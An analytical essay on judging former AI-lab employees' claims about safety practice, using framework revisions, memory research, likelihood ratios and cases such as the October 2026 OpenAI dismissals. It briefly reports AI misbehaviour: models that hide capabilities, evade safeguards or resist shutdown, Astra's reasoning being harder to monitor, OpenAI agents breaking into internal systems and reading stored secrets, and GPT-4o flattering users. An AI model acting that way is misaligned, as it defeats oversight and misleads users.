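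Knowledge of a past incident stays accurate much longer. If a safeguard failed in March 2024 and the company took three weeks to notice, that will still be true in ten years. The same applies to whether the company kept a promise. Jan Leike's claim that Superalignment was short of computing power concerns what OpenAI did before May 2024, so nothing the company has done since can make it false.

How leaders handle objections also tends to change slowly, but a reviewer who relies on an older account is making an inference about the present. If a former employee watched the chief executive overrule the safety team in 2024, their account is evidence of how that executive makes decisions. It is still relevant in 2026 if the same executive is in charge, though it is weaker evidence than a recent example, and it is much less relevant if someone new has taken over.

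### Using framework revisions to date a criticism

Published safety frameworks help a reviewer work out which period a former employee is describing. Anthropic's first version took effect in September 2023, and its ninth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Five of the nine versions date from 2026. OpenAI has made fewer changes. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the first since December 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe.

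The witness in the example, whose window closed in June 2024, could have worked under only the first version at either company. Even small details can help to date what a former employee remembers:

| Detail she remembers | Likely period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's rules required new tests every three months | Before 15 October 2024 |
| OpenAI distinguished "low" from "medium" risk | Before 15 April 2025 |
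| Anthropic's rules required Risk Reports covering all its deployed models | From 24 February 2026 |
| OpenAI had a Frontier Governance Framework | From 28 May 2026 |

These dates are approximate, because staff may see a new rule before the public does. Anthropic released a revised policy on reporting breaches of its framework to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. A former employee who remembers a rule from slightly before its publication may be right. If she places it a year before publication, she probably has either the date or the detail wrong.

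Revisions can also show whether a criticism still applies. Suppose a tester left OpenAI in mid-2024 and complains that its framework ignores models that hide their abilities. That complaint no longer applies, because the April 2025 version added "research" categories for models that conceal capabilities, evade safeguards, resist shutdown, or copy themselves. She could still object that the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three other "tracked" categories, but that would be a new criticism. If she also says that executives approved a 2024 launch before her tests had finished, the revision doesn't affect that claim.

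A revision by Anthropic made one possible criticism outdated and confirmed another. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also said that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version extended the interval between tests to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

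A former tester who says "Anthropic can't meet its three-month deadline" is describing a deadline that Anthropic has since extended. If she says "The last round was late, and some of the tests were too weak", the extension doesn't affect her claim, which the company has admitted. A reviewer would still need the dates of later tests to know whether Anthropic has met the new deadline.

Some revisions loosen a rule. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium risk", but that the April 2025 version allowed it to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were divided about the changes as a whole, and several praised OpenAI for publishing them voluntarily. Someone who left in 2024 and thought the old limit too lax might be even more critical of the new one.

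Revisions can also make a former employee's praise out of date. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and clarified in April that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. An engineer who left in 2025 and admires the promise to pause may be describing a stricter policy than the current one.

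### When the developer says things have changed

A developer can answer almost any former employee by saying that her information is out of date, and this will often be at least partly true. But if reviewers accepted this answer without evidence, they could never use a former employee's account of current practice, because every former employee's information is out of date to some extent.

The reviewer should ask the developer for dated evidence of the change. Suppose the witness says that executives approved launches before safety tests had finished, and the developer replies that this no longer happens. It should be able to provide:

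- the date on which the new rule took effect, with the old and new procedures
- the test logs and approval records for the first launch under the new rule and for the most recent one
- a list of any exceptions since then, with the name of whoever approved each

The logs and approvals matter most because they show whether staff followed the new rule. A developer may need to redact technical details from these records, but it can usually leave the dates in.

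OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes work on securing research environments and monitoring models' written reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A reviewer could start by using OpenAI's announcement to ask when each new safeguard started running, but would need later records to find out how well it worked.

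The rewrite also shows why reviewers should not assume that an announced change has been made. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model as having "critical" cybersecurity capability for the first time, but it still linked to the April 2025 framework.

If the developer provides good evidence that a practice has ended, the reviewer can report that it existed and has since ended. If it provides none, the reviewer still can't assume the practice continues. An accurate record might read: "The witness saw this practice until June 2024. The developer says it has changed but gave no date or records." The same standard should apply to favourable accounts. A developer that quotes a satisfied engineer who left in 2023 also needs to show that what she liked is still in place.

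A change also doesn't prove the critic was right. Easterbrook pointed out that Baxter might have improved its Brazilian subsidiary's financial controls for public relations, or to avoid future lawsuits, without believing the old ones were deficient. A developer may likewise tighten a procedure because its models have become more capable, even if the old procedure was adequate for earlier ones.

### What people forget

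A former employee's memory of a practice may change even when the practice hasn't. In *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11*, Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 3,000 people in seven American cities about how they had learned of the attacks. They asked the same questions a week, 11 months and 35 months after the attacks, though not everyone answered every survey. After 11 months, about 60% of the answers about how people had heard the news matched their first answers, and the figure fell only slightly over the next two years. People remembered where they had been and who had told them better than how they had felt.

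Confidence is a poor guide to which details a person remembers correctly. Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, asked 54 students at Duke University on 12 September 2001 to record how they had heard about the previous day's attacks, along with a recent everyday event. They tested the students again after 1, 6 or 32 weeks. Both memories became less consistent to a similar degree, but the students lost confidence only in the everyday one.

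Both studies compared people's later answers with their first answers, which may have contained mistakes. A launch meeting is also very different from a national disaster. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a former employee has the details right just because the meeting alarmed her and she remembers it vividly. Her recollection of how worried everyone felt may be among the less reliable parts of her account.

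If most of the loss happens in the first year, it is worth interviewing people within months of their leaving, or at least asking them to write down what they remember. If a reviewer first spoke to the witness in the example in December 2026, she would be recalling events from at least 30 months earlier. She may have personal calendar entries or messages to friends from that period that she can lawfully consult. The reviewer can also ask whether something happened before or after a public event, such as a model launch, but should let her answer before suggesting a date. If the best she can do is "May or June 2024", the record should give both months, even if only one fits the rest of the evidence.

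## Examining grievance, money and other interests

A former employee with a good memory may still have reasons to describe her old company unfairly. She may be angry about a dismissal, own shares in a rival, or want to protect a friend who still works there. A reviewer has to ask about such interests, but finding one doesn't settle whether her claims are true.

### Does a grievance make someone less credible?

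The argument that it does has three premises:

1. She has a grievance against the company.
2. Because of the grievance, she wants to damage the company.
3. Someone who wants to damage a company is more likely to make false claims about it.

The conclusion is that a reviewer should believe her less than someone who makes the same claim without a grievance.

How a former employee left doesn't reliably show whether she is angry at the company, though people often infer it from that. She may have been glad to lose her job, or she may have resigned with a friendly farewell and still be furious about an argument she lost. Even if she is angry, she may not want to harm the company. She may want an apology, her job back, or better testing at a company she still likes.

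The third premise may well be correct, but it is incomplete, because someone who wants to damage a company also has more reason to reveal its real failures, which are harder for the company to refute than invented ones. Whether a grievance lowers a former employee's credibility therefore depends on whether it encourages false claims more than true ones.

Suppose a former employee claims that a company launched a model before its safety tests had finished. To use invented numbers, 10% of former employees without a grievance would say this in public if it were true, and 1% would say it through error or malice if it were false. Someone in this group is then ten times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. This figure is called the likelihood ratio, and a higher one means stronger evidence.

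| Speaker | Reports a real failure | Reports a failure that never happened | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grievance | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Grievance, usually honest | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Grievance, often unfair | 60% | 12% | 5 |

In the second row, the grievance triples the rate of false claims, in line with the third premise, but it also makes her six times as likely to report a real failure, so her claim is still better evidence than the calm person's. In the third row, the rate of false claims rises twelvefold, and her claim is worth half as much as the calm person's. Nobody has measured these rates at AI companies, so a reviewer can't assume either row is right.

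A grievance can also result from the failure that someone reports. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, attributed the claim that he had leaked information to a person with knowledge of the situation. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*, he said he had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's secrets from espionage, sent it to the board after a major security incident, and then received an official warning from HR for doing so.

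If Aschenbrenner is right, his grievance and his security concerns have the same origin, and dismissing the concerns because of the grievance would be a mistake. If OpenAI is right, he may be just as angry for a different reason. Either way, he wrote the memo before the company warned or dismissed him, so it would show what he believed about security before he had a dismissal to resent. A reviewer would need the records of the incident to find out whether security was weak.

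A bitter former employee could also mislead without saying anything false by describing three bad launches accurately and leaving out nine good ones. The reviewer should ask her about the other nine launches and about anything the company did well. If she worked there for four years and can't think of an example, it would be sensible to find a second witness to the same launches.

### What studies find about motive and accuracy

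Beri's March 2026 study of 30 whistleblowers gives some evidence about how often grudges play a part. He drew the cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers from the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were executives or mid-level employees.

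Beri inferred whistleblowers' motives from interviews, news reports and academic sources, usually spending between 90 minutes and three hours on a case. He compared what whistleblowers said about themselves with other people's accounts and with the incentives of colleagues who had stayed silent. He could code several motives for one person, and he coded the motive as unclear when the evidence was thin.

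| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |

The first two rows show moral motives in 26 of the 30 people and grudges in 10, so at least six had both. A reviewer who finds a grudge therefore has not ruled out a sincere concern. The zero in the moral row calls for some caution, because whistleblowers like to appear principled and may have persuaded the journalists whose articles Beri used. He considered this bias and thinks it doesn't explain the result. He also cites research by Kesselheim and colleagues on 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although they could receive 15–25% of any money recovered.

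At least 77% of the people in Beri's sample first reported the problem while they still worked for the organisation, so resentment about losing a job can't explain those first reports. The job losses often came afterwards, and Beri classed 20–30% of the cases as unjust termination.

Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half of these people, helped those of 17–30%, and made little difference to the rest. The 17–30% figure is a range because some outcomes are unknown. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a critic has sacrificed her career, or that she has profited from speaking.

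The study can't show how often people with grudges are wrong, because it includes only cases in which the report had some effect. Its ten grudge cases do show that a resentful person can be right about serious wrongdoing. To compare accuracy, a researcher would need true and false reports from people with and without grudges. Beri's cases also seem unusual, since successful reports are a tiny fraction of the total. By his figures, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a true tip may lead to no penalty or an award may take years.

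The choice of famous cases may also help explain why so few of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Beri suggests that a named person makes a better news story.

### Interests that favour or harm the company

A reviewer should ask every former employee, including those who praise the company, the same questions about their interests. Each of the following could influence a former employee for or against the company.

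| Interest | May encourage criticism | May discourage criticism | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | She forfeited shares or owns shares in a rival | She still owns shares in the company | Which shares does she hold, and how much do they matter to her finances? |
| New employer | It competes with the company | It wants the company's business or cooperation | Did anyone there approve or edit her statement? |
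| Litigation | She is suing the company or helping someone who is | A settlement may depend on her silence | Which cases is she involved in, and who pays her lawyer? |
| Advocacy or publishing income | Donors or readers reward alarming claims | Some of her clients may be developers | Does she have grants, fees or a book contract? |
| Friendships | The company dismissed a friend | Friends still work there | Who could gain or suffer from what she says? |

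Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares is some evidence that he believes what he wrote, but people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He still has equity in OpenAI, which gives him a reason to favour it over a competitor, but this doesn't explain his statements well because he criticised both companies.

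It isn't always obvious what would raise a company's share price. A report that it skipped safety tests would probably lower it. But a warning that its next model could endanger humanity also implies to investors that the model will be extremely capable. Coxon seems to have expected this objection, since he wrote in his post that the warning was "not a marketing stunt".

Miles Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because claims about the urgency of AI's dangers "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (Fortune, 2024). He hoped to be more effective at a nonprofit. Brundage also listed Sam Altman among the people who had commented on drafts of his farewell post. A reviewer could ask Brundage whether Altman corrected a mistake, suggested softer wording or changed nothing of importance.

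A former employee's new employer may also review AI developers. In September 2026 two researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join METR. METR benefits when people think companies need outside scrutiny, which could encourage the researchers to describe their old employers' internal checks as weak. But METR also needs developers to give it access, which could lead the researchers to soften their criticism. They may also have friends at the companies they left or own shares in them. If METR reviews either company, it should disclose whether that company's former employee took part and what financial interest that person keeps in the company.

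Reviewers also risk counting the same knowledge twice. If one of these researchers helps write a METR report and later gives another reviewer an interview, their agreement with the report does not independently confirm it.

The reviewer should then compare the interest with the claim. If someone whose shares make up half her savings says that the company ignored a failed test, she is speaking against a large financial interest, which makes it less likely that she is lying. A holding too small to matter to her hardly affects her credibility. Executives who reply to critics also have interests, and often own far more equity than the critics.

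### The three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR during its separate investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

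On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month its security team called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It found chats with him that used disappearing messages.

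OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company accused them of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied telling The Information about concerns over monitoring Astra, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and let its researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also feared OpenAI might use their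 dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

Both also described on X the reasons the company gave them. Korbak wrote that someone at OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He wrote that he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property and that the stated reasons were a pretext.

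Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't.

OpenAI responded on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The company told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that some of it involved that work, although Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly"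 agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, so anyone reviewing the case should ask OpenAI for its reply.

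The public statements leave out most of the evidence that could settle the dispute.

| Disputed point | OpenAI's version | The researchers' version | Evidence neither side had published by the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | They repeatedly mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to outsiders | The information, its recipient and the rule that covered it |
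| Contact with METR | The dismissals weren't about speaking out | Korbak was told that his communication with METR was the reason | The messages and a written reason for dismissal |
| The Astra article | It was reportedly treated as a possible leak | They were not the source | The results of the leak investigation |
| The executive's email | The company has cited "accessing" sensitive information but has not described this incident | Wang had asked IT to end her access | The access log and her request to IT |

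Neither side's reluctance to talk proves much. Companies often avoid discussing individual dismissals for privacy or legal reasons, and the researchers may still have confidentiality obligations. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages may have included evidence that would clear the three.

Balesni and OpenAI may also have had an honest disagreement about what counted as sensitive. Chan quotes the letter's statement that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Balesni could have thought the edited material was safe to share while OpenAI thought it still revealed too much.

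### Using their accounts without judging the dismissals

A reviewer of OpenAI's safety practice doesn't need to decide whether the company was right to dismiss the three former employees, because the answer wouldn't affect whether most of what they might say about that practice is true.

If one of them told a reviewer that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, the reviewer could ask OpenAI for its monitoring tests on both. The results would not depend on who had exchanged Signal messages. Korbak should also know first-hand what data METR requested and what OpenAI supplied, and a reviewer could compare Korbak's account with METR's own record of those exchanges.

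The three researchers' claim that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak could be true even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three, because staff who don't know the reason may fear that they could be dismissed for speaking. But the three had left by then, so they know about the mood mainly from friends. A reviewer could ask current staff in private and find out whether they contacted outside researchers less often after 1 October.

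If OpenAI is right about the misconduct, the three researchers could still be reliable about what they saw, because it has accused them of mishandling information but has not publicly accused them of inventing any. The accusation would be a better reason to be careful with any documents they offered than to doubt their accounts. If the researchers are right, OpenAI gave the public a false explanation, which would be a reason to check its other statements more carefully but wouldn't prove that Astra was hard to monitor.

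In Casar's letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A reviewer could ask for the warnings and the replies without entering the dispute over the dismissals.

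In describing the three, a reviewer should avoid both "whistleblower" and "leaker", since each word takes a side. The lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers" while they were still asking what the three had shared. A neutral note about Korbak might read:

OpenAI dismissed Korbak on 1 October 2026. The company says he mishandled sensitive information. He denies sharing confidential information and says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. The reviewer has not investigated the dismissal and does not rely on either explanation.

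### What the number of critics can show

Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". If staff believe her, fewer of them may criticise the company after they leave, whether or not its safety practice improves. A reviewer who counts public critics has to allow for this.

Suppose that 200 people leave a developer and 5 of them publicly criticise its safety practice. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that 2% of leavers would criticise sound practice, because they disagree about strategy, have a grievance or are mistaken, and that 5% would criticise unsound practice. A reviewer would then expect 4 critics if the developer's practice is sound and 10 if it is unsound.

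If each person decides independently, a standard formula called the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* critics when the expected number is λ:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

The likelihood ratio is the probability of five critics if practice is unsound, divided by the probability if it is sound. The second row of the table shows the results if agreements silence half the people who would have spoken.

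| Situation | Expected if sound | Expected if unsound | Chance of 5 if sound | Chance of 5 if unsound | Likelihood ratio for unsound practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can speak | 4 | 10 | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.24 |
| Half are silenced | 2 | 5 | 3.6% | 17.5% | 4.9 |

Five critics are about four times as probable at the sound company as at the unsound one if everyone can speak, but almost five times as probable at the unsound one if agreements silence half of would-be critics, because a sound company would then usually produce fewer than five. Five critics suggest a sound company when agreements silence less than about 24% of would-be critics and an unsound one when they silence more, so a reviewer who doesn't know whether the true figure is 10% or 40% can't tell which conclusion the critics support.

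In the same model, a complete absence of critics can be weak evidence of sound practice if agreements keep former employees from speaking. It would favour sound practice by about 400 to 1 if everyone could speak, but by only 20 to 1 if agreements silenced half of them and by less than 2 to 1 if they silenced nine out of ten.

The number of critics who speak out reveals even less if companies with more to hide use stricter agreements. Suppose the unsound company has ten would-be critics and silences 60% of them, while the sound company has four and silences none. The reviewer would then expect four critics from each, and couldn't use the number who spoke to tell the companies apart.

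The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Friends may leave together, or one person's post may encourage four others. Five people who sign a joint letter may have made closer to one decision than five, so the reviewer should give their number less weight than the table suggests.

Applying this to a real company would require knowing how many people left, how many were under restrictive agreements and when those agreements ended. For OpenAI, it would make sense to count critics separately before and after May 2024, when the company released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The result would still be rough, because nobody knows the true equivalents of the 2% and 5%.

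Private interviews with a random sample would be more informative than a count of public posts. The reviewer could choose 20 people at random from the 200 who left and ask each the same questions about launches they worked on. This would include satisfied people who never thought of posting about their old employer, and critics who are afraid to. Some would refuse, and the reviewer should report how many, because those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

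## How former employees' factual claims have held up

Some former employees have made claims specific enough to compare with later evidence, such as company admissions, leaked documents and sworn testimony. In the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, documents confirmed that the company could cancel vested equity. Results for most other claims are more mixed. A claim counts as confirmed if the company agrees with it or its records support it, partly confirmed if the evidence supports only some of it, contradicted if better evidence goes against it, and unresolved if nobody has published the evidence that would settle it.

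### GPT-4 in Bing in India

Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with OpenAI. He said the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft reversed its position, and Shaw said that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand but approved them later.

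A public clue had been available for more than a year. Fortune (2023) described a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic. Even an authentic exchange wouldn't show which model had produced the replies, because Microsoft had also tested Sydney in India with older models. Only someone with access to Microsoft's or OpenAI's records could identify the model.

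One sentence in Microsoft's statement of its safety policies is accurate but leaves out the important date. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 to review models before their first release or deployment, and had used them for GPT-4. They did review GPT-4, but some Bing users had already received answers from an early version of it. To evaluate a claim that a model "went through" a safety process, a reviewer needs to know when the review ended and when the first outside user got access.

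Kokotajlo's main claim has been confirmed. His complaint that the board did nothing is harder to judge, because he and Microsoft may be describing the same late approval differently. The tests were small, and nobody has shown that they caused serious harm.

### Superalignment's computing power

Jan Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power has good support, but it is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years. Four days after Leike's thread in May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. The article relied on about six unnamed people. Some of them may have worked on Leike's team, so they are not necessarily independent of him or each other.

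OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Fortune's sources also said that the company had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. If OpenAI meant to spread the total evenly over four years, the team should have received just over a fifth of it by the time Leike resigned, about ten months later:

20% × 10.4 months ÷ 48 months ≈ 4.3%

On that reading, a team that had received 4% of the computing power OpenAI held in July 2023 would have been almost on schedule. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the team's share in later years, even less would have been enough. But someone who joined the team expecting a fifth of the company's computing power could reasonably have felt cheated.

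OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month and moved its work to other groups, so the team couldn't receive the rest of the pledged 20%. OpenAI might argue that alignment research elsewhere in the company counts towards the pledge. The claim is partly confirmed, and a reviewer would need OpenAI's definition of the 20% and its usage records to settle it.

### The rush to launch GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, the model it launched that May. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish the tests by a launch date the company's leaders had set. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". The Post identified them only as people familiar with the matter, so it isn't clear how many of them had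 left OpenAI.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company had not cut corners, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that they had taken place in a single week. This person thought the tests were sufficient but said the company was rethinking how it did them.

In September The Wall Street Journal reported that the safety staff had nine days for testing and worked up to 20 hours a day. The two newspapers may have counted different tests. The Journal also reported that an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. But OpenAI's August safety report rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, which the company's framework allowed. The analysis may have been wrong, or OpenAI may have fixed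 the problem before publishing the rating.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. It admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had launched the update anyway. That was a separate decision almost a year later, so it can't show what happened in May 2024.

The claim that OpenAI compressed the testing is well supported, because even someone who defended the tests agreed with it. People still dispute whether a week was enough. A reviewer could compare the test plan with the tests staff completed, and check which results arrived after the launch decision.

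### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had warned in a memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other important secrets. He said the company dismissed him partly for saying its security was weak.

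A month later The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

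The Times report confirmed that OpenAI had suffered a breach in 2023, but this may not be the incident Aschenbrenner meant. He said a major security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, while he was working at OpenAI. The company told the Times that it had dealt with the 2023 breach and informed the board before he joined, so the two accounts can't both be true of the same incident. OpenAI has not publicly described a second incident. A reviewer could resolve this with the date of the memo, his start date and a list of security incidents.

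Aschenbrenner and OpenAI also disagree about why he was dismissed. He told Patel that the company had explicitly named the memo as the reason it was firing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. Neither has published a record of the meeting, so his claim is unresolved.

During the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into some of the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The break-in is strong evidence about OpenAI's security at that time, but only weak evidence about what Aschenbrenner saw, because the agents got in partly through a recently disclosed flaw and were far more capable than the models of 2023. It is also weak evidence for William Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4,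 for which no confirmation has appeared.

### Rosie Campbell under oath

Rosie Campbell is one of the few former safety researchers who have been cross-examined about a frontier developer. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She had already taken a position on the company's restructuring in 2025, when she joined the former employees' court brief.

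The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it let members look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. She also worried that the directors who joined after Sam Altman's return in November 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

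Campbell knew first-hand what had happened to her team and what jobs she could find, but her views on the mission and the new directors were judgements. In the published accounts of her testimony, she did not allege that OpenAI had skipped a particular safety test.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that AI development needs enormous computing power, which the company obtained through deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The exchange concerned OpenAI's overall need for computing power, so it is not evidence for or against Leike's complaint about his team's share.

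Campbell also testified that she thought xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. This was another judgement, since her career at OpenAI gave her no direct view of xAI. But it went against Musk, whose side had called her, which makes it less likely that she was simply helping him to win. The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's approach was good, since both companies could be careless.

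She also explained why she had supported Altman's reinstatement in 2023, when more than 700 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. She had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its people would end up at Microsoft. The letter is therefore poor evidence that everyone who signed it trusted Altman, and a critic who signed it hasn't necessarily changed her mind since.

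Campbell's testimony is broadly consistent with what she wrote when she left. In her 2024 resignation message, quoted by Futurism, she said she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year". Futurism links her decision to leave to Miles Brundage's exit and the end of the team. She wrote the message long before Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, so they can't have shaped that part of her account.

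According to The Mendocino Voice's summary, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team and would also disband Superalignment. But OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment in May of that year. Either Campbell misremembered the order or the reporter conflated two events, and a reviewer would need the court transcript to find out which. Her main point, that OpenAI closed both teams, is correct either way.

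OpenAI's best answer came from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on its board. KTVU's *Live updates*, which gives his name as Jeremy Kolter, quotes his testimony: "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He said that about 200 people there worked on safety, on tasks such as training models to respond properly and monitoring their use after release. This doesn't contradict Campbell, who was describing teams that studied the longer-term risks of AGI. A company can close those teams and still employ many people to make its current products safer. Kolter also joined the board in August 2024, after Superalignment had closed and GPT-4o had launched.

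### Why the verdict does not settle her claims

The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May after less than two hours. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, explains that the jury found Musk had waited too long to sue. It therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Campbell was right about its safety work. Musk said he would appeal.

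During the trial, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to Fortune (2026). Musk's legal claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A verdict for Musk would have been a ruling on what OpenAI owed its donors and would not have added support for Campbell's claims.

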